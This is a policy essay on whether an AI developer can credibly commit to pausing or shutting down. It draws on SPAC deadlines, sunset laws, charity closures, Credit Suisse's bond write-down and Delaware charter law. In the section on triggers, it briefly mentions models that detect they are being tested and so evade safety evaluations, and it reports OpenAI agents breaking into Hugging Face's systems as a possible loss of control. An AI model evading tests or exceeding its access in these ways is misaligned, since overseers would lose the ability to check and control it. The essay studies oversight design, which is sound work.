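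In February 2023, Kroll's *SPAC Market Report* counted 348 SPACs due to expire that year, including 92 in March with more than $26 billion in trust. During 2023, 193 SPACs announced that they would liquidate, according to SPACInsider's *Full-Year 2023 SPAC Review*.

| SPACs that went public in 2021 | Number | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Had announced a liquidation | 266 | 43% |
| Had announced a merger but not completed it | 94 | 15% |
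| Were still looking for a company to buy | 78 | 13% |
| Remainder, mostly completed mergers | 175 | 29% |

The 172 SPACs in the middle two rows were all more than two years old, so most had outlived their original deadline. Across the whole market, 234 of the 267 SPACs still active at the end of 2023, or 87.6%, had extended their deadline at least once. That figure exaggerates how easy it is to avoid closing, because it excludes SPACs that had already liquidated. Still, deadlines that can be changed by a vote are often extended.

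Extending a SPAC's deadline only partly avoids the shutdown, because shareholders who don't want to wait can take their money out. If a SPAC with $200 million in trust gets approval for another year, but investors holding 80% of the shares ask for cash, it returns $160 million roughly on time and continues with $40 million. Shareholders use this right heavily. Among SPACs that completed mergers in December 2023, investors redeemed an average of 98% of the shares instead of keeping a stake in the new business.

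Winning a shareholder vote to extend the deadline can also be hard. Digital World Acquisition, which planned to merge with Donald Trump's media company, struggled to gather enough support in 2022 before it won an extension to September 2023 (Boardroom Alpha, *SPAC Daily*, 2022). It extended again and completed the merger in March 2024. Its shareholders were unusually enthusiastic, and a SPAC with less enthusiastic investors might not have lasted that long.

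Stock exchange rules also let a SPAC trade for only 36 months, a limit its shareholders don't control. The exchanges have sometimes allowed a short grace period for a company about to complete a deal, and the slowest SPAC that SPACInsider knew of took 43.6 months. Even so, an outside body with little to gain from another extension makes it much harder to keep postponing the end.

Some closed-end funds also have an end date in their charter, which reassures investors that they will eventually receive the full value of the investments behind their shares. A closed-end fund sells a fixed number of shares, which investors then trade among themselves, often for less than those investments are worth. If a fund holds $10 of investments per share but its shares trade at $9, liquidation gives shareholders an extra dollar per share. The manager would rather continue, because the manager earns fees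 for as long as the fund exists.

Shareholders may be able to vote to remove a fund's end date. In one common design, the fund can become permanent only if it first offers to buy back every share at full value and enough money, such as $200 million, remains afterward. The manager then has to persuade investors to stay when they could take their money out at no loss. A simple majority vote would protect investors less, because the majority could keep everyone else's money in the fund too.

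### Public agencies under sunset laws

Under a sunset law, an agency's authority expires on a set date unless legislators pass another law to renew it. Colorado adopted the first general state sunset law in 1976, and about 35 states had followed by the early 1980s. Supporters hoped that agencies would have to justify their existence and that useless ones would disappear. Colorado closed only a few minor boards in its first round of reviews.

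Texas has one of the most active sunset review systems. Its Sunset Advisory Commission, made up mostly of legislators, reviews each agency about every 12 years and recommends whether to keep it. By the early 2020s, after more than four decades, the state had abolished roughly 40 agencies outright and about 50 more by moving their work elsewhere, according to the commission's own totals. That is less than one outright abolition a year, with about 130 agencies subject to review. The reviews often change how agencies work, so they can be worthwhile even when no agency closes.

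When an important agency is about to expire, legislators usually rescue it. In 2017 the Texas legislature finished its regular session without renewing the state's medical board, which licenses doctors. The governor called a special session, and legislators renewed the board within weeks. Nobody seriously wanted Texas to stop licensing doctors. Politicians had used the deadline as leverage in an unrelated dispute. An expiry date on a large AI developer could lead to the same kind of bargaining, because hospitals, businesses and government departments would by then depend on its products.

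Political scientists disagree about how often government agencies shut down when they have no fixed end date. In *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976), Herbert Kaufman found that 148 of the 175 federal organizations he studied from 1923, nearly 85%, still existed in 1973. But in *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002), David Lewis found that 62% of the federal agencies created since 1946 had ended by 1997.

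Much of the gap between Kaufman's and Lewis's results comes from which organisations they counted. Kaufman compared the agencies that existed in 1923 with those that existed in 1973, so an agency created in 1930 and abolished in 1950 never appeared in his figures. He also started with agencies that had already survived until 1923, whereas Lewis followed new ones, which are more fragile. The results also depend on whether a merged or reorganised agency counts as having ended. Lewis has the better evidence on how long a new agency is likely to last, while Kaufman's figures suggest that an established one is hard to remove.

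Lewis also found that agencies were more likely to end after political control changed. People who had not created an agency and did not benefit from it were more willing to close it. Most of the agencies in these studies had no expiry date, so some of the Texas closures would probably have happened without a sunset law.

### What makes a date hold

Four conditions help explain why some of these organisations closed and others did not, and an AI developer barely meets any of them.

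| Condition | Spend-down foundation | SPAC | Agency under a sunset law | AI developer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Someone else holds the money | No, but spending uses it up | Yes, in a trust account | Yes, legislators control the budget | No |
| Someone gains from closure | Recipients of larger, earlier grants | Shareholders, who get cash | Taxpayers, by a little each | Rivals, and the public if the danger is real |
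| It ends unless someone acts | Sometimes | Yes | Yes | No |
| A living founder wants it to end | Often | No, sponsors want a deal | No | Founders are alive but want to build AI |

Setting an organisation to close by default is clearly not enough to make it close. Agencies under sunset laws close unless legislators renew them, and legislators also control their money, yet most survive because the people who use or work for an agency care more about keeping it than anyone cares about closing it. SPACs also close by default, but they have thousands of investors who want their cash back. The comparison is rough, since a medical board does useful work and a SPAC without a deal does not, but it suggests that an end date holds best when somebody with power expects to be better off once it arrives.

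An AI developer's shareholders would usually expect to be much worse off if it closed. Imagine a company worth $500 billion as a going concern, whose cash, chips and buildings would sell for $50 billion. Its shareholders would lose 90% of the value of their shares if it closed on its end date, so they would vote to extend. A SPAC shareholder with $10 in the trust account gives up far less by taking the $10. Delaware allows companies of limited duration, so a developer could add an end date to its charter. That would make closure the default, but it wouldn't change what the shareholders want.

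The right to withdraw money wouldn't solve the problem either. An investor who dislikes a SPAC's extension can leave and avoid any further risk, but someone who thinks an AI developer has become dangerous would still be exposed to that danger after selling its stock. The people with most reason to insist on the end date are outside the company and have no vote on whether to move it.

A developer also can't easily put its main assets in a trust account, because it needs its chips and model weights to do business, whereas a SPAC has no use for its cash until it finds a merger. A spend-down foundation gets poorer as its end approaches, but a successful developer has more to lose by shutting down each year.

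Several founders of OpenAI and Anthropic still run them, and a founder who sincerely wanted to close a developer would have great influence over its staff and directors. But these founders are in a different position from Chuck Feeney, who had irrevocably given up his fortune before he asked his foundation, Atlantic Philanthropies, to spend it, and who regarded the spending as the achievement. AI founders hope to achieve something by building, and many believe the most valuable part of the work is still ahead. Bill Gates has been free to bring his foundation's closing date forward, but an AI founder with the same freedom could just as easily postpone the developer's.

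## Do closures triggered by an event work?

An AI developer is more likely to promise to close if its work proves too dangerous than to promise to close on a fixed date. Someone then has to decide whether the work has proved too dangerous, and anyone who would lose from the closure can dispute that decision. Some charities have still closed promptly when the triggering event occurred. In banking, certain bonds become worthless after a stated event, and investors are still in court over whether one occurred in March 2023.

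### Charities that won, and a program that failed

Freedom to Marry had one goal, the right of same-sex couples to marry anywhere in the United States. When the Supreme Court recognized that right in June 2015, the group's founder, Evan Wolfson, said that "the right thing to do is shut it down" (WCLK, 2015). By October it had closed its Washington office and stopped taking donations (The Chronicle of Philanthropy, 2015). Its last day of business was February 29, 2016 (Dallas Voice). A second marriage-equality group, the American Foundation for Equal Rights, announced its closure a month after the ruling (The Advocate, 2015).

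Nobody could dispute that the Court had ruled, and Freedom to Marry's leaders had planned the closure for months. Other organizations wanted to hire its staff. The organization closed, but many of its staff moved to a new group, Freedom for All Americans, which applied the same campaign methods to other gay and transgender rights.

The March of Dimes also achieved its original goal but stayed open. President Franklin Roosevelt founded it in 1938, as the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, to fight polio. In 1955 a huge trial showed that Jonas Salk's vaccine worked, and in 1958 the foundation turned to birth defects. In *The Volunteers* (1957), the sociologist David Sills had used a study of its volunteers to examine how organizations replace a goal they have achieved, which he called the succession of goals. He found that many volunteers valued the organization for more than its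 work on polio, and he thought it could take up a new cause. The foundation had some 3,000 local chapters and was very good at raising money, and closing it would have wasted both. Its later work has probably done the public good. But the directors of an AI developer would have even more to preserve and could easily think of new purposes for it.

An AI developer that closed on safety grounds would be admitting that its work had gone wrong, so No Lean Season is a closer comparison. Through this program, the charity Evidence Action lent poor farm workers in Bangladesh about $20 to travel for work in the hungry months before the rice harvest. The program grew out of experiments between 2008 and 2011 in which researchers offered some households small grants or loans and compared them with households that got no offer. In the first round, an incentive worth about $8.50 led an extra 22% of households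 to send someone away to work. The families who received money also ate considerably more, according to Evidence Action's *Exited Programs*. After a second successful study in 2014, the charity built the program, which expanded from 82 villages in 2016 to 699 in 2017, according to the National Christian Foundation.

Evidence Action tested the larger program with another randomized trial in 2017. GiveWell's *Evidence Action's No Lean Season* (2018) reports that the trial found no significant effect on migration. Since the loans could help only by getting people to travel, there was little reason to expect any other benefit. Economists who had worked on the program later argued that loan officers had mostly chosen people who would have traveled anyway. If so, the lending was at fault, and the original idea may still be sound.

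GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors, named No Lean Season one of its nine top charities at the end of 2017. The next year, GiveWell and Evidence Action agreed that the program should lose that status, and Evidence Action stopped seeking money for it, according to GiveWell's *Update on No Lean Season's top charity status*. In January 2019, Evidence Action was still trying to work out what had gone wrong, NPR's *Why This Charity Isn't Afraid To Say It Failed* (2019) reported. It ended the program later that year. By then it had also broken with its local partner over allegations of financial impropriety, and it judged that spending the money elsewhere would do more good than rebuilding the program.

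The bad result led to a pause, and Evidence Action closed the program only after a second problem arose. The charity also had other programs to run. A company that only builds AI would find the same decision much harder.

### Credit Suisse's bonds

When a bank loses money, its shareholders normally bear the loss first. After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators wanted more investors to bear a failing bank's losses before taxpayers did. Banks therefore began to issue Additional Tier 1 (AT1) bonds, which pay high interest but which the bank must cancel or convert into shares if a specified event occurs. As with a stop commitment, the investors will most want to escape their promise when the bank most needs them to keep it.

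Credit Suisse, then Switzerland's second-largest bank, had issued about 16.5 billion Swiss francs (about $17 billion) of these bonds. In March 2023 its customers were withdrawing money so fast that the Swiss authorities arranged for UBS to take it over. On March 19, the financial regulator, FINMA, ordered Credit Suisse to write all the bonds down to zero, and it did. The bank's shareholders still received UBS shares worth about 3 billion francs.

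The bonds had two triggers. One required Credit Suisse to cancel the bonds if its core capital, the shareholders' money available to absorb losses, fell below a set percentage of its assets, weighted by risk. The threshold was 7% or lower, depending on the bond. The bank had reported about 14% at the end of 2022, so this measure still looked healthy while the bank was failing.

The other trigger, a "viability event", depended on judgment. ION Analytics' *Credit Suisse AT1 viability-event fine print points to write-down risk* describes two versions. In the first, the write-down was essential to prevent insolvency because the usual ways of raising capital would not be enough. In the second, the bank had a commitment of extraordinary public support that "has, or imminently will have, the effect of improving" its capital adequacy, and the regulator believed the bank would fail without it.

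FINMA (2023) argued that Credit Suisse met these terms when it received emergency loans backed by a government guarantee. But a loan doesn't obviously improve a bank's capital. A bank that borrows 50 billion francs can pay departing customers, but it also owes 50 billion more, so it is no richer. The government also issued an emergency rule that same Sunday authorizing FINMA to order the write-down. One lawyer asked ION Analytics why Switzerland needed to change the law if the bonds already allowed it.

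About 3,000 bondholders appealed. On October 1, 2025, Switzerland's Federal Administrative Court annulled FINMA's order in a test case, according to its *Unlawful write-off of AT1 capital instruments* (2025). The court held that no viability event had occurred, because Credit Suisse still met its capital requirements and the public support had provided only cash. It also found the emergency rule unconstitutional. Bahar's *The Federal Administrative Court rules that depreciation is contrary to the law* (2025) reports that Credit Suisse itself had written in an email on the afternoon of March 19 that the bonds' terms did not permit a write-down.

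Bahar criticizes the ruling as too formal. Credit Suisse met the rules on paper, Bahar argues, but it had lost the market's confidence and could not have survived without fresh capital, which it got by merging with UBS. The bonds were already trading at around 30% of their face value, so investors had seen the danger. Bahar's account of the bank's condition is convincing, but the clause referred to capital, and the bondholders had a fair case for holding the regulator to that wording.

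The bondholders have so far gained nothing from the ruling. FINMA appealed, and Switzerland's Supreme Court suspended the annulment, so the write-off still stands, according to IISD's *Switzerland faces ISDS claims over Credit Suisse AT1 bond write-off* (2026). Some investors have also brought claims under investment treaties. In March 2026 the Supreme Court refused three bondholders access to files on FINMA's discussions with UBS, according to Bloomberg's *Credit Suisse AT1 Holders Lose Bid to See Confidential Files* (2026). In July a US appeals court rejected a suit over about $370 million of claims because Switzerland has sovereign immunity, according to Corriere del Ticino's *AT1 Credit Suisse, respinto negli USA il ricorso contro la Confederazione* (2026).

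The main appeal was still pending on October 22, 2026, when Bilanz's *Bundesgericht stützt Streichung der CS-Boni* (2026) discussed a related decision. In it, the Supreme Court upheld the cancellation of Credit Suisse bankers' bonuses and faulted the lower court for reading the law too narrowly. That is a bad sign for the bondholders, though the two cases involve different rules. Even if the bondholders win, Bahar doubts that anyone can revive the bonds and thinks the dispute may turn into a claim for damages.

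### What a workable trigger needs

A trigger should be a fact that outsiders can observe, like the marriage ruling, and it should track the danger. Credit Suisse's capital ratio was easy to observe, but it gave no warning of a run on the bank.

Whoever declares that the trigger has been met should not lose by doing so. Credit Suisse said its bonds' terms did not allow a write-down, while the Swiss regulator FINMA, which had no money at stake, said they did. But FINMA had its own interest in the outcome, because it wanted the merger to succeed and the write-down made the deal more attractive to UBS.

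A trigger's wording should leave little room for reinterpretation. Oxford Law Blogs (2026) attributes part of the trouble at Credit Suisse to the bank's freedom to define the regulator's power in its own bonds. It recommends that regulators leave banks no discretion over that power and check the clauses before anyone buys the bonds. Slaughter and May's *AT1 Write-down and conversion triggers* explains that British and EU laws give the authorities a direct power to write bonds down, so they don't have to rely on such a clause. An AI developer should likewise not draft its own trigger alone. But a precisely worded trigger could miss some dangers, because nobody can list them all in advance. A developer could therefore combine a numerical trigger with a broader one that an outsider applies, as the bonds do.

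Finally, the consequence should take effect before anyone can litigate it. FINMA's order erased the bonds in a day, and more than three years of lawsuits have not restored them. Opponents of Sweet Briar College's closure sued months before it was due, which gave them time to save the college. A developer could promise that training will stop as soon as the judge declares the trigger met, and stay stopped during any lawsuit. Money set aside in advance could serve a similar purpose. But speed also makes mistakes more harmful, so the immediate consequence should be reversible, such as a pause rather than the deletion of model weights.

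### Possible triggers for an AI developer

Several developers have published triggers based on a measured capability. Karnofsky's primer for the Carnegie Endowment gives the example of a model that could coach a malicious novice through making a chemical or biological weapon. The ideal test would measure whether novices given the model succeeded more often than a control group without it. Nobody could safely run that experiment, so evaluators can instead ask volunteers to do similar laboratory work with a harmless germ, or ask the model questions about chemistry and biology.

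The developer or an outside evaluator could run these tests, but either result would be open to dispute. If the model does well, the developer can object that it had memorized the answers, or that answering questions is much easier than making a weapon. If it does badly, critics can object that the testers did not try hard enough to draw out its abilities. Karnofsky suggests acting when a model seems close to the dangerous capability, before it is clear that the model has it. This lowers the risk of missing the danger but raises the risk of a false alarm, so it is a sensible rule for adding safeguards or pausing but a poor one for closing a company.

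One possible trigger is a failed safety test, in which the model behaves badly or its safeguards break. For instance, an outside team might try to trick the model into helping with an attack. The developer can argue that the scenario was unrealistic, or fix the fault and ask for another test. Retesting is reasonable after a real repair, but it can also let a dangerous model pass by luck. Suppose an unsafe model has a 20% chance of passing each test. If its developer may try five times, the chance of at least one pass is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. The promise should therefore limit the number of attempts and let someone other than the developer choose the tests. Tests are likely to raise false alarms when the situations are very artificial, and to miss dangers when the model can detect that it is being tested.

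A serious incident is easier to establish, because victims, regulators and independent investigators can all examine what happened. False alarms should be rare, since something has gone wrong. People would argue about cause and severity. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, for example, one side could call it a badly secured test and the other a loss of control over AI. A promise could reduce such arguments by specifying a number of deaths or an amount of damage. But the first serious incident could also be the catastrophe, so this trigger may come too late, as the capital ratio did at Credit Suisse. It also gives the developer a reason to hide smaller incidents.

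A rival's lead, the trigger in OpenAI's stop-and-assist clause, is the hardest of these to measure. The most capable models may be secret, and public test scores reveal little about what a company will build next. An independent panel with confidential access to both companies could make a better estimate, but it would need the rival's cooperation. The rival might exaggerate its progress to win the developer's help, or hide it to protect its secrets. A false alarm would lead a careful developer to give up its place to a company that was not close to AGI, while a missed lead would leave the two companies racing when they should be working together. A panel's estimate could justify opening talks with the rival, but it is weak grounds for an irreversible closure.

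### Why most alarms could be false

Even a fairly good test can produce mostly false alarms if the danger is rare. Suppose evaluators test 1,000 models, 10 of which are dangerous. The test catches 90% of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones.

| | Dangerous models | Safe models | All models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alarm | 9 | 99 | 108 |
| No alarm | 1 | 891 | 892 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

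Only 9 of the 108 alarms are real, or one in twelve. Let d be the share of models that are dangerous, s the chance that the test catches a dangerous one, and f the chance that it flags a safe one. The share of alarms that are real is then

ds / (ds + (1 − d)f).

If one model in five were dangerous, about 69% of the same test's alarms would be correct. People who disagree about how likely a model is to be dangerous will therefore disagree about how likely an alarm is to be correct, even if they accept the test's error rates. Two directors could read the same report and reasonably vote differently on whether to close the company.

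The chance of a false alarm also grows with each model tested. If a developer tests ten safe models and the errors are independent, it has a 65% chance of at least one false alarm. If it had promised to close permanently after any alarm, it would probably have to close even though it had never built a dangerous model.

It can still be right to act on an alarm that is probably false. If stopping would prevent the harm completely, it is worthwhile on average when the harm from a dangerous model is more than twelve times the cost of stopping. The harm would have to exceed $12 billion to justify a pause that costs $1 billion, and $6 trillion to justify a closure that destroys $500 billion of value. An AI catastrophe could be that bad, but directors would be very reluctant to close a company knowing the alarm had an eleven-in-twelve chance of being false.

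A second test would reduce false alarms. If evaluators gave the 108 flagged models another test that was equally accurate but made independent errors, it would flag about 8 of the dangerous ones and 10 of the safe ones, so nearly half of the confirmed alarms would be real. A developer could therefore pause after the first alarm and close only if a different team, using a different method, confirmed the danger. A second test that made the same errors as the first would help much less. Requiring confirmation also raises the expected number of dangerous models missed from 1 to 1.9, so a model that passes the second test should stay paused until someone can explain why it failed the first.

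## Can a company's founding documents bind it to shut down?

A developer could write its trigger into its charter, the founding document that every company files with the state. (OpenAI's Charter is not such a document.) Directors can rewrite a published policy alone, but they usually need the shareholders' agreement to amend a charter. OpenAI Group and Anthropic are both Delaware companies, and Delaware law gives a charter more power to stop a company's work than to end the company. But the people who would lose from a stop can usually repeal the clause that requires it.

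### Why a trigger can't simply end the company

The Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law* lets a charter limit a company's life to "a specified date", such as December 31, 2035. The charter cannot instead make the company expire whenever an independent panel declares its models too dangerous. Section 102(d) lets most charter provisions depend on outside facts, including a decision by "any person or body", but it makes an exception for clauses that limit a company's life.

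Two other kinds of Delaware company can have such a clause. One is the close corporation, which has at most 30 shareholders and no public stock offering. Under the Delaware Code, its charter can give any shareholder the option to dissolve it when a specified event occurs. A developer that raised money from many investors or paid its staff in stock would soon have too many shareholders to qualify, so its shareholders would probably lose the option before the company built anything dangerous.

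A limited liability company (LLC) is more flexible and is run under an agreement between its members. Under the Delaware Code's *Limited Liability Company Act*, it dissolves when an event named in that agreement occurs. Members can normally cancel the dissolution with the vote needed to amend the clause that names the event, but the agreement can forbid this. An LLC is therefore the best form for a company that is meant to close automatically. Investors in large public companies generally prefer corporations, although OpenAI's main business was an LLC until the 2025 restructuring.

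An ordinary Delaware corporation dissolves by the same steps as a nonprofit with voting members, except that shareholders vote instead of members, usually according to how much stock they own. Shareholders can dissolve the corporation without the directors' approval if everyone entitled to vote consents in writing.

Even a fixed end date is easy to escape. Under section 242 of the Delaware Code, the directors and a majority of the voting stock can change it. If they don't do so in time, section 311 gives them three more years to revive the company, with a new end date or none at all. A company that expired at the end of 2035 could return in 2038. It couldn't carry on its business in the meantime, but its owners would only have to keep its assets together to be able to resume.

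A charter provision that says a company will close is mostly a promise its shareholders make to one another. They would all profit from releasing one another from it. Schelling saw the same weakness in a house buyer's bet with a third party that he won't pay more than a set price, since the third party can be paid to release him.

### A charter that stops the work

A charter could instead take away the company's power to do the dangerous work. It can limit the business a company may conduct, and section 102(d) does allow such a limit to depend on an outside decision. For example, the charter could prohibit the company from training a more capable model once the panel has declared the current one too dangerous. The company would still exist and could still sell its older products.

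If the company trained the model anyway, it would be acting beyond its powers. Section 124 of the Delaware Code lets a shareholder ask a court to stop this. It also lets the attorney general ask a court to stop the unauthorized business or dissolve the company. A charter limit would therefore give the attorney general a role in policing a for-profit company's promises, which a public official doesn't normally have.

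Delaware courts give charters a lot of freedom. In *Jones Apparel v. Maxwell Shoe* (2004, reported by Justia), a judge upheld a charter clause that took away the directors' usual power to set the date that determines which shareholders may act on a proposal. The judge wrote that the law allows "wide room for private ordering" when an arrangement is in the charter. A charter clause banning a company's central activity goes much further, but the charters of single-project companies often forbid them to do anything else.

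### Making the clause harder to repeal

A charter can require more than a simple majority to repeal the stop clause, and nobody can then remove that requirement with a smaller vote. If repeal takes 90% of the stock, a foundation that owns 12% can block it alone. But developers keep selling new stock to pay for chips. If the company doubled its shares and the foundation bought none of the new ones, the foundation's stake would fall to 6% and the other shareholders could outvote it.

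A veto share avoids this problem. It is a single share in its own class, and the company needs its holder's consent to take certain steps. The holder can be an outsider with no right to the company's profits. Section 151 of the Delaware Code lets a charter give a class of stock almost any voting power and make that power depend on an outside event. Anthropic's trust already uses a special class of stock to elect directors.

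The charter needs to spell out the veto. Delaware law gives each class of stock a separate vote on amendments that would harm its "powers, preferences, or special rights", but courts read those words narrowly. In 2022, Fox Corporation amended its charter to protect its officers from some lawsuits. Holders of its nonvoting stock argued that this required a separate vote of their class because it took away their right to sue. They lost in 2024 because that right was not a special right of their class, according to the opinion on the Delaware Courts website.

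A company can also escape a clause without amending it, by merging with a company whose charter doesn't contain it. In *Elliott Associates v. Avatex* (1998), some shareholders could block such a merger because their veto covered changes made "by merger, consolidation or otherwise". Shareholders in an earlier case had lost because their charter lacked those words. Section 271 of the Delaware Code also lets a company transfer everything it owns to a wholly owned subsidiary without a shareholder vote, unless its charter requires one. A developer could therefore move its chips and model weights into a subsidiary with no stop clause.

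The company might be able to use the same share to get around the ban on triggered expiry. The charter could say that once the panel makes its finding, only the holder of the veto share may vote on dissolution. As the only eligible voter, the holder could then dissolve the company in writing, without the directors. Reversing the dissolution would take a majority of the stock that was entitled to vote on it, so the other shareholders could not revive the company without the holder. This follows from the wording of the statute, but no court is known to have ruled on such a clause, and a judge might decide that it amounts to a forbidden expiry clause.

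### Promises outside the charter

Directors have less freedom to bind a company by other means. Under section 141(a) of Delaware's corporate law, the board runs the company unless the statute or the charter says otherwise. While fighting a hostile takeover by Mentor Graphics, Quickturn's directors adopted a rule that would have stopped a newly elected board from removing one of the company's takeover defenses for six months if doing so would help the bidder. Delaware's Supreme Court struck the rule down in *Quickturn v. Shapiro* (1998) because it deprived the new directors of a power central to their job.

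In *Omnicare v. NCS Healthcare* (2003), directors had agreed to a merger that was certain to go through because shareholders with most of the votes had promised to support it. When a better offer arrived, the same court held, three to two, that the directors should have kept the right to withdraw. Later judges have read the decision narrowly, but both cases weigh against a board that wants to bind its successors. A resolution that no future board will train a model above a certain level would probably last only until a future board disagreed.

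Before the investment bank Moelis & Company went public in 2014, it agreed that its board would need its founder's approval for many decisions. A pension fund that owned stock sued in 2023, and the next year a judge held that much of the agreement was invalid. Arrangements that take away "a significant portion" of a board's authority must be in the charter, according to an opinion published by Delaware Courts.

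Delaware's Supreme Court reversed that decision on January 20, 2026, because the pension fund had sued too late. *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Invalidation Of Stockholder Agreement* (Hoggatt, Hoschander and Goudiss, 2026) explains that the founder's rights could lawfully have been put in the charter. This made the agreement "voidable", meaning it stood unless someone challenged it in time, and the fund had waited nine years. The court did not decide whether the agreement had broken the law.

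Opponents can challenge a void promise at any time, even just before the trigger occurs, while a voidable promise becomes harder to challenge as time passes. Under the Supreme Court's test, an arrangement is void only if the company had no lawful way to achieve the same result, according to Business Law Today's *Current Month (January 2026)* (2026). A charter clause that ended a company on a trigger might be void under that test, because section 102(d) rules it out. Its defenders could reply that a veto share would have achieved the same result. Judges are still working out how to distinguish void from voidable acts. LexBlog's *Chancery's Deep Doctrinal Dive into the Definition of Voidable v. Void* (2026) describes a June 2026 opinion that discusses the question for much of its 100-plus pages.

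Delaware's legislature had already responded to the first *Moelis* ruling in 2024 by adding section 122(18), which lets a company promise a current or future shareholder that it won't take certain actions, or will take them only with the approval of a named person or body. A safety organization could buy some stock and sign a contract requiring the developer to stop training when an outside panel tells it to. A term is unenforceable if it conflicts with the charter or would be illegal if the charter contained it. A promise that the company will expire when a trigger occurs would therefore probably fail, but a promise to stop training could work. However, the safety organization could release the developer from the contract at any time.

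### What public benefit status adds

If the directors of an ordinary company closed a profitable business for the good of humanity, they would risk a lawsuit. In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), a Delaware judge held that the people running the classified-advertising site Craigslist could not pursue a public mission at their shareholders' expense. Directors of a public benefit corporation have more discretion, because profit is only one of the interests they must balance.

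The law leaves that balancing largely to the directors. Under section 365 of the Delaware Code, they have done their duty if they were informed and disinterested, unless "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve" of the decision. Suppose two boards receive the same estimate, a 10% chance that their new model will contribute to a disaster. One board stops work, and the other continues because it expects a rival to release a similar model anyway. A judge would probably uphold both decisions, so PBC status protects directors who want to stop but does little to compel reluctant ones.

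Only shareholders can sue over the balancing. In a private company, they must own at least 2% of the stock, a stake worth $10 billion if the company is worth $500 billion. In a listed company, $2 million of stock is enough if that is less than 2%. Going public makes it far easier to find someone who can sue, but courts would still apply the same lenient test to the directors. The public can't sue, because the directors owe no duty to the people who are supposed to benefit.

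A charter can make the duty stricter. Under Section 365, a failure to balance properly does not count as disloyalty or bad faith when the directors have no conflict of interest, "unless the certificate of incorporation so provides". A founder could remove that protection and expose directors to damages if they ignored a trigger, but doing so might also make good directors harder to recruit.

A PBC can give up its status. The Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law* (2017) required holders of two-thirds of the stock to approve any amendment or merger that would do this. Delaware dropped that rule in 2020, so directors and holders of an ordinary majority of the stock can now approve the change unless the charter requires a larger vote.

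### Will the owners always find a way around it?

A skeptic might say that this drafting is pointless because the owners of a very valuable company will eventually get what they want. They can amend the charter, and if every shareholder agrees, a judge will probably let them do so even if the charter forbids it. A charity responsible for enforcing the shutdown clause can decide not to. A founder could give an outsider most of the company's stock, locked until the shutdown trigger occurs, so that the outsider could then take control and close the company. But the outsider would then own most of a very valuable company and have a strong reason to keep it open.

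The skeptic is too pessimistic about judges. Under Delaware's statute, a rule requiring a larger vote can't be repealed with a smaller one, and *Avatex* shows that courts enforce vetoes even when a company tries a clever way around them. If an outsider holds a veto share and refuses consent, the shareholders have not all agreed.

The skeptic's case is stronger where no outsider has a veto. In 2019, directors of the retailer Sears Hometown were planning to liquidate one of its two main businesses. The controlling shareholder, Eddie Lampert, changed the company's bylaws to make this harder and removed two of the directors. In 2024 a Delaware judge held that he had acted lawfully, because he sincerely believed the liquidation would destroy value. Directors who tried to close an AI developer might meet the same response, and its owners would have far more money at stake.

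The outsider also doesn't need a valuable stake. Some companies separate control from profit, an arrangement called steward ownership. In 2018 the German search engine Ecosia gave a foundation 1% of its shares and a veto over any sale of the company. In 2022 the owners of the clothing company Patagonia put all of its voting stock into a purpose trust. Neither outsider would make a fortune by agreeing to a sale. Both arrangements have lasted so far, but only for a few years and at companies worth far less than a leading AI developer.

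These arrangements protect a business that its staff and customers want to keep. A veto meant to close a business would have less support. When Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel in 2025, the US government received a single "golden share" with a veto over some plant closures. That September, the company dropped a plan to stop processing steel at an Illinois plant after officials reportedly threatened to use the veto. A government that relied on an AI developer might want a golden share to prevent the developer from shutting down.

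*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, argues that OpenAI and Anthropic weakened their shareholders' power but remained exposed to employees and suppliers with large stakes in future profits. It gives the example of OpenAI's staff and Microsoft, who got Sam Altman reinstated after the company's nonprofit board fired him in 2023. Even if a charter forbids a company to train models, the company's researchers can resign and train them elsewhere.

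### A model clause

A founder who wanted to use the strongest of these tools might write something like this:

1. If the Safety Panel certifies that a model meets the danger test in Schedule A, the company may not train or release a more capable model until the panel withdraws its certificate. Neither the company nor its investors may choose the panel's members.
2. If a second panel confirms the danger using different tests, only the holder of the Class S share may vote on dissolving the company.
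3. The company may not change or avoid these terms without that holder's consent, whether by amendment, merger, conversion, transfer to a subsidiary or otherwise. The company also needs that consent to reverse a dissolution.
4. The Class S share carries no right to profits and its holder may not sell it. A holder who accepts anything of value from the company or its investors must pass the share to a named successor.

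The founder should adopt the clause before selling any stock. Investors who bought later would know about it and would find it harder to complain when it took effect. If the company waited, the existing shareholders would have to vote to give up their say over dissolution.

The first provision is fairly strong because the stop begins as soon as the panel issues its certificate and continues if everyone else does nothing. The second is the weakest point because it requires one person or organization to choose to destroy a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. The holder might also be sued. The *Sears Hometown* opinion says that controlling shareholders may generally refuse to support a change, but if they use their votes to change the company's course, they must not harm it knowingly or through gross negligence. A holder would therefore be safer blocking a repeal than ordering a closure.

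The company could also bargain, for example by offering to spend $5 billion on safety research if the holder agreed to repeal the clause. The holder would gain nothing personally but might believe that the research would do more good than the closure. Requiring the consent of three holders would make repeal less likely. If each had a 30% chance of giving in and they decided independently, the chance that all three would do so would be less than 3%. But they would hear the same arguments and face the same political pressure, so the real chance would be higher.

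## Could OpenAI's nonprofit or Anthropic's trust order a stop?

Two existing bodies, the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, might act as the outside enforcer of a stop clause. Both have real power over a pause, but neither can dissolve its company alone.

### What OpenAI's foundation controls

OpenAI's memorandum of understanding with the California Attorney General (2025), dated October 27, contains many of the commitments the company made to keep the attorneys general from blocking its 2025 restructuring.

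The foundation holds a special class of stock that gives it the sole power to appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them. The company needs the foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell material assets or give any other new stock voting rights on directors. These powers last only as long as the foundation keeps the special stock, which its board may decide to give up.

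On safety and security issues, OpenAI's directors may consider only the mission, whereas directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) normally also weigh shareholders' financial interests. If delaying a model would cost shareholders $20 billion and slightly reduce the chance of a disaster, an ordinary PBC board could decide that the reduction was not worth the money. OpenAI's board may not count the $20 billion at all, but it could still argue that a delay would help careless rivals.

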